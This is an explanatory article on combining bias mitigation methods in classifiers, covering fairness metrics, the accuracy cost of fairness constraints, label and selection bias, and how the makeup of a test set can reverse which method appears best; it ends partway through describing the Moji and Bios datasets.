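# Combining several bias mitigation methods in one classifier: effects on accuracy and fairness

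## What is combined and what is measured

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. It may mark a loan applicant as likely or unlikely to repay, or a comment as toxic or harmless. Developers train it on examples that people have labelled, and the classifier often makes more mistakes about some groups of people than about others. A mitigation method is any change to the training data, the training procedure or the finished classifier's outputs that is meant to reduce those differences. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have proposed hundreds of such methods over about fifteen years. A developer can apply several to the same classifier, but it is not obvious in advance whether their effects will add up or interfere with each other.

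A comment filter shows why someone might want more than one measure of a classifier. Jigsaw, a technology incubator owned by Google's parent company, trained a classifier to score comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages for toxicity. Early versions gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the problem to the training comments. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. Roughly one comment in ten was toxic, so these figures imply that somewhat more than half of the comments containing the word were toxic. A model that treats the word as a sign of toxicity will do well on such data. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, Jigsaw's model had performed well on its test set, and users found the false alarms.

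Dixon's team added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen because they contained the affected words. They then tested the filter on 77,000 sentences made by inserting identity words into templates. For each word, they took the absolute difference between its false alarm rate and the overall rate, then summed these differences. The sum fell from 74.13 to 52.94. With the same amount of randomly chosen Wikipedia text it was 77.72, so the improvement came from the choice of passages rather than the extra data. Most of the gap remained. A developer could then penalise it during training, or treat the scores of comments with these words differently after training.

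The problem has outlived this particular fix. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five commercial moderation services and found that they still leaned on identity words. Given 200 toxic and 200 harmless sentences about Jewish people, Google's service flagged 385 of the 400. (Jigsaw's own public service, Perspective, closes on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.)

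### Three places to intervene

Pre-processing methods change the training data, in-processing methods change the training procedure, and post-processing methods work on the trained model, usually on its outputs.

Deleting the column that records the protected attribute, such as sex or race, often does very little to reduce bias, although it is the obvious change to make to the data. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, trained a decision tree on US census records to predict who had a high income. Removing the sex column barely changed the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to have a high income (16.48 percentage points with the column and 16.65 without it), because other columns correlate with sex.

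Reweighing, one of the methods they tested instead, keeps every record and every label but makes some records count for more. Each combination of group and label gets the weight

$$W(\text{group}, \text{label}) = \frac{P(\text{group})\,P(\text{label})}{P(\text{group}, \text{label})}$$

The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. Kamiran and Calders give an example with five men and five women applying for a job, where the employer accepted four of the men and two of the women. Half the applicants are women and 60% of applicants were accepted, so if sex and acceptance were unrelated, accepted women would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the data. They actually make up 20%, so their weight is 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. Rejected women get a weight of 0.67, accepted men 0.75 and the one rejected man 2. With these weights,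 each group has the equivalent of three acceptances and two rejections. The developer then trains as usual, but counts each mistake according to the example's weight. With the rough figures for "gay" above, reweighing would give each harmless comment containing the word a weight of a little over 2, and each toxic one a weight of about 1/6.

In-processing works on the loss, the number that training tries to lower and that normally reflects prediction errors alone. A fairness penalty adds a second term that grows with the gap between groups. Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, introduced a penalty of this type, MinDiff, and applied it to two large industrial systems. In the notation of *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022), the total loss is

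$$\mathcal{L}_T = \mathcal{L}_P + \lambda \mathcal{L}_M$$

where $\mathcal{L}_P$ is the prediction loss, $\mathcal{L}_M$ the gap term and λ a weight that the developer sets.

Suppose a filter flags too many harmless comments about one group. In each training step, the program scores a batch of comments and computes the prediction loss. It then splits the harmless comments by whether they mention the group and compares the two sets of scores. MinDiff measures the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when the two sets have the same distribution and grows as they move apart. The program adds λ times that distance to the prediction loss and adjusts the model to lower the total. It compares scores rather than false alarm rates because training needs a quantity that changes smoothly, and a rate jumps whenever a comment crosses the cut-off.

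When λ is zero, this is ordinary training. Nobody knows the right value beforehand, so experimenters try many. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) reports a sweep over seventeen values from 0 to 10. A constraint is similar to the penalty, but it sets a maximum for the gap instead of penalizing it. Either one may reduce accuracy.

Post-processing can leave the model exactly as it is. Most classifiers produce a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, showed how to choose a separate threshold for each group:

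1. Run the trained model on labelled examples.
2. For each group and each possible threshold, work out what share of the toxic comments the filter would catch and what share of the harmless ones it would wrongly flag. This gives each group a curve of achievable pairs.
3. If only one of the two rates has to match, pick a point on each curve where it does. If both have to match, find a pair that both groups can reach, which may require choosing at random between two thresholds for one of them.
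4. Among the pairs that qualify, take the one whose errors cost least.

The drawback is that the system must know each person's group when it decides. Kamiran and Calders ruled this out for their own methods because they thought it contradictory to use the protected attribute to make decisions independent of it, and legally risky for whoever is responsible for the decisions. The objection is weaker for a comment filter, where the "group" is a word in the text that anyone can read.

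The choice of method also depends on what the developer can access. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023) point out in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* that pre-processing suits a developer who has the training data but perhaps not the model. A company that rents a finished model can adjust only its outputs.

### The same accuracy, different mistakes

In a made-up example, a filter judges 200 comments. Half of them mention a minority group, and 20 comments in each half are toxic.

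| | No mention of the group | Mentions the group |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic and flagged (true positives, TP) | 10 | 18 |
| Toxic but passed (false negatives, FN) | 10 | 2 |
| Harmless but flagged (false positives, FP) | 4 | 12 |
| Harmless and passed (true negatives, TN) | 76 | 68 |

Each column is a confusion matrix, and all but one of the usual measures come straight out of it.

| Measure | Formula | No mention | Mentions | All 200 |
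|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| F1 score | TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN)) | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / all | 14% | 30% | 22% |

The filter makes 14 mistakes in each half, so its accuracy is the same in both. But it is three times as likely to flag a harmless comment if the comment mentions the group, and five times as likely to miss a toxic comment if it doesn't.

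Two measures express this as a gap. The demographic parity difference, also known as the statistical parity difference, is the gap between the shares flagged, 30% minus 14%, or 16 percentage points. The equalized odds difference combines the gaps in two error rates. The true positive rate, the share of toxic comments caught, is 50% in one half and 90% in the other, a gap of 40 points. The false positive rates are 10 points apart. Researchers either sum or average the two gaps, as Waller and colleagues note, which gives 50 points (0.5) or 25 points (0.25). Some software reports the larger gap, 40 points (0.4). Figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers follow the same convention.

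A classifier can also be fair by one measure and unfair by the other. If 40% of the comments in one half were toxic and 20% in the other, a filter that never made a mistake would have a demographic parity difference of 20 points and an equalized odds difference of zero. Hardt and colleagues made this one of their main arguments against demographic parity. It matters for combinations because a developer may pair methods built for different measures, such as reweighing, which targets parity in the labels, and group thresholds, which often target error rates.

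Suppose the developer raises the threshold for comments that mention the group, until the filter wrongly flags only 4 of the 80 harmless ones. The higher threshold also lets more toxic comments through, so the filter now catches only 10 of 20. Both columns of the first table are now the same, so every gap is zero, and accuracy is still 86%. But F1 for all 200 comments has dropped from 0.67 to 0.59, because F1 does not count harmless comments that pass, and the filter now misses half the abuse in both halves. Reporting only accuracy would hide this drop, and the people targeted by the abuse might well consider F1 the more important number.

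AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, cannot be calculated from a confusion matrix. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Since it depends on the ranking and not on any threshold, it can distinguish a poor model from a badly placed threshold. On a dataset of mostly implicit, machine-written hate speech, Hartmann and colleagues found nearly the same accuracy for Google's service and Perspective, 62.7% and 61.6%. Google's service wrongly flagged 39.1% of the harmless sentences, while Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% and missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Perspective ranked the sentences much better, with an AUC of 0.83 compared with 0.65 for Google's service, but lost most of that advantage because of its threshold.

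Computing AUC separately for each group can also miss bias. Dixon and colleagues simulated a model that gave inflated scores to every comment containing one particular word, toxic or not. The AUC was 0.93 within each group of comments but 0.79 over all the comments together, because harmless comments with inflated scores outranked toxic ones from other groups.

Accuracy, F1 and AUC measure overall performance across the whole test set. To judge a mitigation method, researchers compare these scores and the gaps between groups with those of a baseline, the same classifier trained without mitigation. All of these figures depend on which examples are in the test set, and a classifier that has learned the training data's biases can score better on a test set that shares them.

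### Sequences, joint training and ensembles

The simplest way to combine methods is to run them in sequence, with each working on the output of the one before. A developer reweighs the comments, trains on the weighted data with a penalty, and then sets a threshold for each group. In an experiment in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026), an in-processing method ran until the gap fell below a preset level, such as 0.1 in demographic parity, and then post-processing took over. The combination did slightly better in some cases, but its results generally fell between those of the two methods used alone. The experiment covered only two tabular datasets, but it is a reason to be careful about assuming that the benefits of two methods add up.

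Methods can also act jointly in the same training run and adapt to each other. For example, the loss might combine a fairness penalty with an adversary, a second model that tries to guess the protected attribute from the classifier's output while the classifier learns to make the guess fail. Reweighing can also happen during training. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, describe work in which Petrović and colleagues learned the weights through adversarial training, whereas Kamiran and Calders set them beforehand with a formula.

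An ensemble merges the predictions of several trained models, often by a vote. Each model may be trained for a different fairness goal or on a differently balanced sample. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for anything that combines several models or several mitigation stages, which would include methods simply applied one after another.

Hort and colleagues surveyed 341 publications, gathered mainly through searches in October 2021 and July 2022. Seventy of these, about one in five, applied more than one mitigation method. Forty-seven used methods at different stages and 26 used several at the same stage (three did both). In-processing methods were the most common, appearing in 60 of the 70, compared with 38 for pre-processing and 22 for post-processing.

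Only three publications intervened at all three stages. One of them, by Iosifidis and colleagues in 2019, combined methods both in sequence and in an ensemble. It drew samples with equal numbers from each group and label, trained a classifier on each sample, merged the classifiers into an ensemble, and then set thresholds by group.

These counts are more than four years old, and they leave out methods that work only on text or images, so the comment filter would not appear in them. They also measure how often researchers applied several methods, not how often they tested whether the combination did better than each method alone.

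There is less evidence about working developers. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) examined GitHub projects that used fairness toolkits and found in-processing in 44.8% of them and pre-processing in 37.9%. The credit-approval projects collectively used all three stages, though not necessarily on the same classifier.

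## What theory predicts about cost and about combining

Researchers often expect a classifier to lose accuracy when it is made fairer. If it already makes the best possible decision about each person, forcing it to decide differently can only make it less accurate. This argument holds as long as the classifier is optimal and the recorded labels are right. Much of the theory is about what happens when one of these conditions fails, which also gives some idea of when a second mitigation method will help.

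### The price of moving a threshold

Suppose an employer knows the probability p that each of 200 applicants would do the job well. Hiring an applicant is the right decision with probability p and rejecting them is right with probability 1 − p, so the most accurate policy is to hire everyone with p above 0.5. Reversing one of these decisions lowers the expected number of correct decisions by |2p − 1|, which is 0.02 for an applicant with p = 0.51 and 0.98 for one with p = 0.99.

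Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, proved a more general version in which false positives and false negatives can have different weights, set by a parameter c between 0 and 1. The best unconstrained threshold is c, and each reversed decision adds |p − c| to the expected weighted error. When the two kinds of mistake matter equally, c is 1/2 and the increase is half of |2p − 1|, because each mistake then counts as half a point.

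In a made-up example, group A has 50 applicants with a probability p = 0.8 of being a correct hire and 50 with p = 0.4. Group B has 20 with p = 0.8 and 80 with p = 0.4. The employer hires the 70 people with p = 0.8 and rejects the other 130, so it can expect 70 × 0.8 + 130 × 0.6 = 134 correct decisions, an accuracy of 0.67. It hires 50% of A and 20% of B, a demographic parity difference of 30 percentage points.

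Hiring 30 more people from B would close the gap. Each has a 0.4 probability of being a correct hire, so hiring them instead of rejecting them lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.2 per person, and accuracy falls to 0.64. The employer could instead reject 30 of the people it was going to hire from A. This is levelling down, closing a gap by making results worse for the better-off group. Here it would reduce accuracy further, to 0.58, because each reversal lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.6.

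In general the cheapest solution moves both thresholds. Let t be the amount of accuracy that the employer will give up to reduce the gap by one unit, and let π be a group's share of all N applicants. Hiring one more person from A adds (2p − 1)/N to accuracy but widens the gap by 1/(πN), so it is worthwhile only if 2p − 1 is greater than t/π. For B the sign flips, because hiring from B narrows the gap. This gives the thresholds

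$$T_A = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{t}{2\pi_A}, \qquad T_B = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{t}{2\pi_B}$$

which is the form that appears in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024). In the example, closing a gap of 0.30 costs 0.03 in accuracy, so t is 0.1 and the thresholds are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The threshold for A has moved, but nobody in A is close enough to be affected. If B made up only a fifth of the applicants, its threshold would move four times as far as A's. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) explains that moving the larger group's threshold less preserves more accuracy.

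All 80 of the remaining applicants in B are exactly at their threshold, so the employer would have to choose 30 of them by lot. Alabdulmohsin (2020), in *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization*, proved that in a fairly broad setting the best fair rule also uses one threshold per group and may choose randomly among people exactly at their threshold.

If the employer tolerates a gap at least as large as the one the most accurate rule already produces, the fairness constraint doesn't reduce accuracy. Menon and Williamson showed that beyond that point, each further reduction of the same size in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before, because the decisions that lose the least accuracy are reversed first.

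If the employer cannot use group membership when it decides, the best rule has to estimate it from the other columns in the data. The rule raises or lowers each applicant's threshold according to how likely the applicant is to belong to a particular group. Some applicants will therefore get a correction meant for a group they don't belong to.

### When the recorded labels are wrong

All of this assumes that p is correct. But the employer would have estimated p from past ratings, and managers may have given poor ratings to good workers from group B. Suppose the true p for the 80 lower-scoring applicants in B is 0.6 rather than 0.4. The original policy then has a true accuracy of 0.59, and hiring 30 of these applicants raises it to 0.62. Measured against the managers' ratings, the same change still appears to lower accuracy from 0.67 to 0.64.

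Parity helps here, but it doesn't produce the best policy. An employer who knew the truth would hire everyone in B and reach 0.67.

Nobody has a full set of unbiased labels for a real dataset of this kind, so Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) used simulations in *Unlocking Fairness*. One simulation used COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants from a county in Florida. The researchers treated its records of who reoffended within two years as the truth, then corrupted those labels by varying amounts. They trained an ordinary classifier and three fair ones on the corrupted labels. The fair classifiers used reweighing, a parity penalty, or a parity penalty computed on additional unlabelled data. They sometimes had a lower F1 than the ordinary classifier when scored against the corrupted labels. They did better than the ordinary classifier when scored against the original labels, and their advantage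 grew as the corruption increased.

This result depends partly on the test data, which Wick and colleagues had subsampled so that both groups had the same true rate of reoffending. That favours a method that pushes towards equal rates. They reply that a classifier can satisfy parity without being accurate even when the true rates are equal, as a coin toss does. When they ran the test without the subsampling, parity lowered F1 at first and helped only after the label corruption became severe enough.

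Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved the stronger result that a fairness constraint can lead training on biased data to exactly the rule that is best on the true data. They assume that the developer has unlimited data and that the best rule selects the same share of both groups and makes random errors at the same rate in both. In the data for group B, people may then go missing at a rate that depends on their true label, some true positives may be labeled negative, or both. With enough bias, most of the people left in B's data whom the best rule would select have negative labels, and ordinary training rejects the whole group.

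The constraint that fixes this is equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates and ignores false positives. It works for two reasons:

- The bias hits true positives in B at the same rate whether or not the best rule would select them. The best rule therefore still has equal true positive rates when the developer measures them on the biased data, and the constraint doesn't exclude it.
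- Rejecting everyone in B now means rejecting everyone in A as well, which causes a large number of visible errors in a group whose labels are sound.

Other methods do worse in the same model:

| | True positives missing from B | True positives in B mislabelled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Recovers the best rule | Recovers it | Recovers it |
| Equalized odds | Recovers it | Fails | Fails |
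| Reweighting | Recovers it | Recovers it | Fails |
| Demographic parity | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Demographic parity fails because the best rule violates it on the biased data. If half of each group are true positives but half of the true positives in B are missing from the data, a best rule that makes no mistakes selects half of A but only a third of the remaining people in B. Equalized odds has a similar problem with mislabelling, because some of the people whom the best rule correctly selects from B count as false positives.

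Even equal opportunity works only if B is small enough and the labels are not too noisy. Suppose the best rule is wrong 40% of the time. The formula in the paper implies that if B makes up a quarter of the population, equal opportunity works as long as some of B's true positives remain in the data. If B makes up half, more than a third of them must remain. With fewer, the most accurate rule that satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data rejects everybody in both groups.

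Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, showed that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They extended the result to cases where some people's labels are noisier than others', and identified when demographic parity can also recover the best rule, which Blum and Stangl had ruled out based on a counterexample. For more general kinds of classifier, their result requires the most accurate classifier on the true data to be fair already, a substantial assumption that the biased data alone cannot confirm. Blum and Stangl mention that outside evidence supports something close to this assumption in one setting, where different groups commit certain crimes at similar rates but police arrest them at very different rates.

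Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, assume that the labels are correct but that the features may distinguish qualified from unqualified people less well in one group. In their example, qualified people in both groups average 4 on an exam. Unqualified people average 0 in the privileged group and 1 in the other, and all scores have a standard deviation of 1. If qualified and unqualified people are equally common, the most accurate pass marks are 2 for the privileged group and 2.5 for the other. About 2.3% of qualified people in the privileged group then fail, compared with 6.7% in the other. Lowering the second pass mark to 2 makes these rates equal, but the share of unqualified people who pass in that group rises from 6.7% to 15.9%, and the group's overall error rate rises from 6.7% to 9.1%.

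A pass mark of 2 would have been the most accurate if the unqualified people in the second group had also averaged 0. Dutta and colleagues proved that an "ideal" version of the data like this always exists, in which the fair classifier is also the most accurate. But they construct the ideal data to suit the fair classifier, and they acknowledge that other constructions may work equally well. A developer therefore cannot use the proof to determine whether the real data are biased, or in which direction. They suggest collecting more features, which helps whenever the new features add information about the label.

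### What a second method can add

Suppose a developer applies two methods that both target demographic parity. In the hiring example, the first method makes the classifier hire 30 more people from B. As the second method, the developer fits group thresholds to the new outputs, but no gap remains, so the thresholds stay the same. If the first method had added only 20 people, the refitted thresholds would have added the other 10, for the same total loss of accuracy, 0.03. Either way, the combination gives the same result as one well-tuned method.

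*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* proves that an in-processing method and a post-processing method both approach the same best trade-off between accuracy and fairness as the data grow. This fits its finding that combining the two mostly gave results between those of each method alone. With limited data, a second method has a little more room to help because the two methods have different sources of error. The in-processing method suffers if training stops before it reaches the optimum, while the post-processing method relies on an extra model that makes mistakes when estimating group membership.

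Combining methods becomes risky when the developer does not refit the second one. Suppose the developer worked out the threshold correction on the baseline, where B needed 30 more hires, and then applied it to a model that training had already corrected. B would get 60 more hires instead of 30. The employer would now hire 80% of B and 50% of A, so the gap is 30 points again but in the opposite direction, and accuracy by the recorded labels is down to 0.61. (If the true p is 0.6, true accuracy actually rises to 0.65. The reversed gap is still there.)

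Wick and colleagues saw an overshoot of this kind with single methods. They made positive examples from the protected group rarer in the training data but not in the test data. The classifiers with reweighing and with the ordinary parity penalty both compensated for a shortage that was absent from the test data, so they favoured the protected group. The more they overcompensated, the lower their F1. The classifier that computed its penalty on unlabelled data stayed close to parity, because those data did not have the shortage. A developer who adds a second method could likewise measure the remaining gap on data that resemble the population where the classifier will be used.

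Two methods are most likely to work well together when they correct different faults. Suppose 60 of 100 similar applicants from group B would do the job well. Thirty of those 60 are missing from the training data, and managers record another 10 as failures. The data then contain 20 recorded successes among 70 people.

| Correction | Successes / total | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 / 70 | 29% |
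| Fix the 10 wrong labels | 30 / 70 | 43% |
| Count each recorded success twice | 40 / 90 | 44% |
| Fix the labels, then count each success twice | 60 / 100 | 60% |

With either correction alone, the estimate stays below 50% and the classifier rejects the whole group, but with both it gets the right answer. This depends on each correction matching the fault it is meant to fix. A developer who looked only at the faulty data might choose a weight of 3.75, which brings the estimate to 60%. If someone later fixed the labels and kept that weight, the estimate would rise to 74%.

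*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) gives real examples of label bias and selection bias. The example of label bias is a widely used American healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same risk score. The example of selection bias is the Dutch tax administration's fraud detection system, which relied heavily on tips from the public. People may have been quicker to report foreigners, and if so, fraud by foreigners would have been over-represented in the system's data.

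Favier and colleagues show that, within a group, label bias makes the recorded probability a linear function of the true one, while selection bias multiplies the odds by a constant. They also point out that equal rates are not enough to undo label bias. In the healthcare case, a correction has to change the labels of the right patients. One that only balances the totals could move the model even further from the truth.

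Blum and Stangl give an example in which reweighting has no effect. Suppose group B contains 800 people, a quarter of whom are true positives, the same share as in group A. Two thirds of the 600 negatives go missing, and labellers mark half of the 200 positives as negative. That leaves 400 people with 100 recorded positives, still a quarter. Reweighting doesn't change the data because the recorded rates already match, although half the true positives have the wrong label. An equal opportunity constraint can still recover the best rule. A developer who has already reweighted the data may therefore have good reason to add a constraint, even if the recorded rates match.

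### Methods with incompatible targets

Combined methods can also have opposing effects. In the hiring example, the employer's true positive rate for group A is 67% and its false positive rate is 25%, measured against the recorded labels. The next table shows what happens to group B if the employer hires more of that group's applicants at p = 0.4 and changes nothing for group A.

| Extra hires from B | Share of B hired | True positive rate in B | False positive rate in B | Accuracy, recorded labels | Accuracy if true p is 0.6 |
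|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 33% | 8% | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 15 | 35% | 46% | 25% | 0.655 | 0.605 |
| 30 | 50% | 58% | 42% | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 40 | 60% | 67% | 54% | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 60 | 80% | 83% | 77% | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Equalizing false positive rates requires 15 extra hires from B, demographic parity requires 30, and equal opportunity requires 40. If a developer trains for equal opportunity and then sets thresholds for parity, the second step reverses 10 of the 40 extra hires from the first. No number of extra hires from B equalizes both error rates at once, so equalized odds would also require worse decisions about A.

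Calibration, which means that a score of 0.4 corresponds to a 40% chance in every group, creates a similar conflict. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved that calibrated scores cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates across groups, unless the groups have the same share of positives or the predictions are perfect. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, in *On Fairness and Calibration*, found that calibration is compatible with equality in only one error measure, such as the false negative rate. A developer who calibrates the scores for each group and then adds a method for equalized odds will therefore usually have to choose between the two goals, because tuning cannot achieve both.

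### Whether thresholds are enough

If the best fair rule is a threshold for each group, a developer may not need to combine methods. It would be enough to train the most accurate model available without considering fairness, then set the thresholds. Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that this comes close to the best possible result under equal error rates, provided the model's scores are close to the true probabilities. Researchers have since published hundreds of methods that they claim do better.

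Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that two mistakes had distorted the comparisons. Researchers often compared methods built on different underlying models, so a new method could score better only because its model was more accurate. They also tended to require exactly equal error rates from post-processing while allowing other methods a small gap, and exact equality lowers accuracy more.

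Cruz and Hardt dealt with the first mistake by "unprocessing". They took a model that a fairness method had altered and chose the group thresholds that gave the highest accuracy, with no fairness constraint. This shows how good the underlying scores are. To deal with the second, they developed a way to set thresholds for any permitted gap, so they could compare all the methods at the same level of fairness.

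Their main experiment used five prediction tasks from US census survey data, such as income and employment, with four racial groups. The procedure for each task was as follows:

1. Train 1,000 models, 50 for each of 20 algorithms. Four of the algorithms were ordinary ones, and the other 16 included a pre-processing or in-processing method.
2. Unprocess all 1,000 and pick the most accurate on validation data.
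3. Set group thresholds on that one model for each permitted gap in error rates, in steps of 0.01.
4. Compare the results with all 1,000 original models on test data.

On all five tasks, the single model with adjusted thresholds matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. Further experiments, including one on a medical expenditure survey, brought the total to 11,000 models and gave the same result. Adjusting thresholds also takes little compute, whereas one of the strongest in-processing methods took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model it was built on.

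This is the best evidence that a second method is often redundant, but on three of the five tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing had been trained with a fairness method. For travel time and employment, that method was a pre-processing step that removes correlations between the features and race. For predicting who had moved house, it was an in-processing method. The best results on those tasks therefore came from a combination. Cruz and Hardt attribute this to the fairness method producing more accurate scores. They suggest that extra computation may be one reason, since some fairness methods use much more of it. The first method in a combination may thus be useful even if the thresholds alone close the gap.

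The argument for thresholds alone also requires that the system know each person's group when it decides, which many organisations cannot arrange, and that its scores be close to the true probabilities. Cruz and Hardt think the second condition is plausible for tables of survey data, where standard algorithms work very well, but they did not test images or text. They also note that other researchers have constructed cases in which thresholds are not optimal. They looked only at error rates, so their results offer less guidance to developers with other goals. They tested every model on held-out records from the same surveys as the training data, so any bias in those records also affected the evaluation.

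## Why the choice of test set can reverse the result

Researchers usually test a classifier on a random part of their data that they set aside before training, as Cruz and Hardt did with census surveys. This is an in-distribution test set, whose examples come from the same source as the training data and share its biases. Such a test shows whether the model has learned anything beyond its training examples, but it can mislead researchers about a mitigation method.

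On a random test set of the Wikipedia comments that Jigsaw used, a filter that flagged every comment containing the word "gay" would be right about most of them. The word is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. If a developer stops the filter from relying on it, the filter loses some correct answers, and its accuracy on this test set may fall. On an out-of-distribution test set, whose examples researchers drew or built differently, the shortcut may no longer help, so the same change can raise the filter's accuracy.

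### How the mix of examples decides the winner

Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer for a share q of the test examples and the wrong answer for the rest. Let a₁ be a model's accuracy on the examples where the shortcut helps, and a₂ its accuracy where the shortcut misleads. Its overall accuracy is

$$A(q) = q\,a_1 + (1-q)\,a_2$$

In a made-up example, a baseline has accuracy a₁ = 0.95 on test examples where the shortcut works and a₂ = 0.60 where it fails. A combination of two mitigation methods has a₁ = 0.90 and a₂ = 0.80. If the shortcut works for 95% of the test examples, the baseline's overall accuracy is 0.9325 and the combination's is 0.895, so combining the methods seems to lower accuracy by almost four points. If the shortcut works for only half of the examples, the same two models score 0.775 and 0.85, and the combination is more accurate.

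The two models tie when the baseline's advantage on the easy examples, 0.05q, equals its disadvantage on the others, 0.20(1 − q). That happens at q = 0.8, where both have an accuracy of 0.88.

The choice between one method and two also depends on q. Suppose the first method alone gives a₁ = 0.93 and a₂ = 0.72.

| q | Baseline | One method | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9325 | 0.9195 | 0.895 |
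| 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.888 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.775 | 0.825 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

The baseline is the most accurate when q is above about 0.86, the single method between 0.73 and 0.86, and the combination below 0.73. Researchers whose test sets differ in q could therefore recommend different models.

If a method lowers both a₁ and a₂, the baseline is more accurate at every q, so the choice of test set does not change which model wins. A loss of accuracy on an in-distribution test set is therefore ambiguous, because the method may have removed a shortcut or may have damaged the model. Researchers can distinguish these cases by reporting a₁ and a₂ separately, which also lets readers calculate the accuracy for the q they expect in practice.

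All this assumes that a₁ and a₂ stay the same when the mix changes, which is reasonable if researchers change only how many examples of each kind they include. The assumption fails if the new examples are also harder or come from people who write differently.

### Kinds of out-of-distribution test set

Template sentences give researchers the most control. Only the identity word changes between sentences, as in the tests by Dixon's team, so any difference in the score comes from that word. But these sentences are short and artificial, and a filter that handles them well may still fail on real comments.

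A group-balanced resample uses real examples and changes only how many come from each group, or from each combination of group and label. This is the closest researchers can get to changing q alone. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, worked out when a constraint that equalises error rates improves accuracy in a population whose group shares differ from those in the training data. Their calculation is similar, with the majority group's share in place of q. Suppose the baseline misclassifies 10% of the majority and 30% of the minority, while the constrained model misclassifies 16% of each. The constraint then improves overall accuracy only if the majority makes up less than (30 − 16) / (30 − 10), or 70%, of the population.

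Maity and colleagues also tested this on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. They compared a classifier under a tight equalized odds constraint with a baseline under a loose one, and split the defendants into four groups by sex and by whether they were white. On ordinary test data, the tightly constrained classifier was slightly less accurate than the baseline, 66.0% against 66.8%, averaged over 100 random splits. When the researchers resampled the test data so that all four groups were the same size, the tightly constrained classifier was more accurate, 65.2% against 63.4%. These differences are small, but the same reversal occurred on census income data.

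Balancing the groups doesn't guarantee this outcome. Maity and colleagues constructed a case where the best classifier for the target population satisfies the fairness constraint, but enforcing that constraint on the biased training data lowers accuracy in the target population.

Researchers can go further and choose examples on which a known shortcut fails. HANS, for example, is a set of sentence pairs in which shared words do not indicate whether one sentence follows from the other. If the shortcut is wrong on every example, q is zero and the test measures a₂ alone. Such a test cannot detect overcorrection, because a model that had learned the opposite of the shortcut would get a perfect score.

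Test data from another place or period, such as patients from other states for a hospital model, better reflect what happens when an organisation adopts a classifier. But the share of each group, the frequency of the outcome and the way records are kept may all differ at once, which makes it hard to say why a model did better or worse. *No evaluation without fair representation* (Legast, Calders and Fouss, 2026) mentions census data from a period with a different level of bias as one option, but warns that such data are likely to have other unwanted biases.

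Testing a toxicity filter on a second dataset of comments has a similar problem. It can show whether the filter learned more than the quirks of the first dataset, but the two teams of labellers may have followed different instructions. If one team labelled a comment toxic and the other would have called it merely rude, some of the filter's apparent mistakes would be disagreements between labellers.

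### The same methods on two versions of a test set

*Uncertainty Estimation for Debiased Models* (Kuzmin, Vazhentsev et al., 2023) applied seven mitigation methods to text classifiers, one at a time, and tested each method on an imbalanced and a balanced version of two datasets.

In Moji, the classifier labels tweets as happy or sad. The protected attribute is the author's ethnicity, with the tweet's dialect as a proxy. In the training data, 80% of the tweets in African American English are happy and 80% of those in Standard American English are sad, so a classifier could label 80% of tweets correctly from dialect alone. The imbalanced test set has the same proportions. In the balanced test set, half of the tweets in each dialect are happy and half are sad, so relying on dialect would give the right label only half the time.

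Bios consists of short biographies, and the classifier predicts which of nine professions each person has. The protected attribute is gender. In the imbalanced test set, about 91% of the nurses are women and 82% of the surgeons are men. In the balanced version, each profession has equal numbers of men and women.
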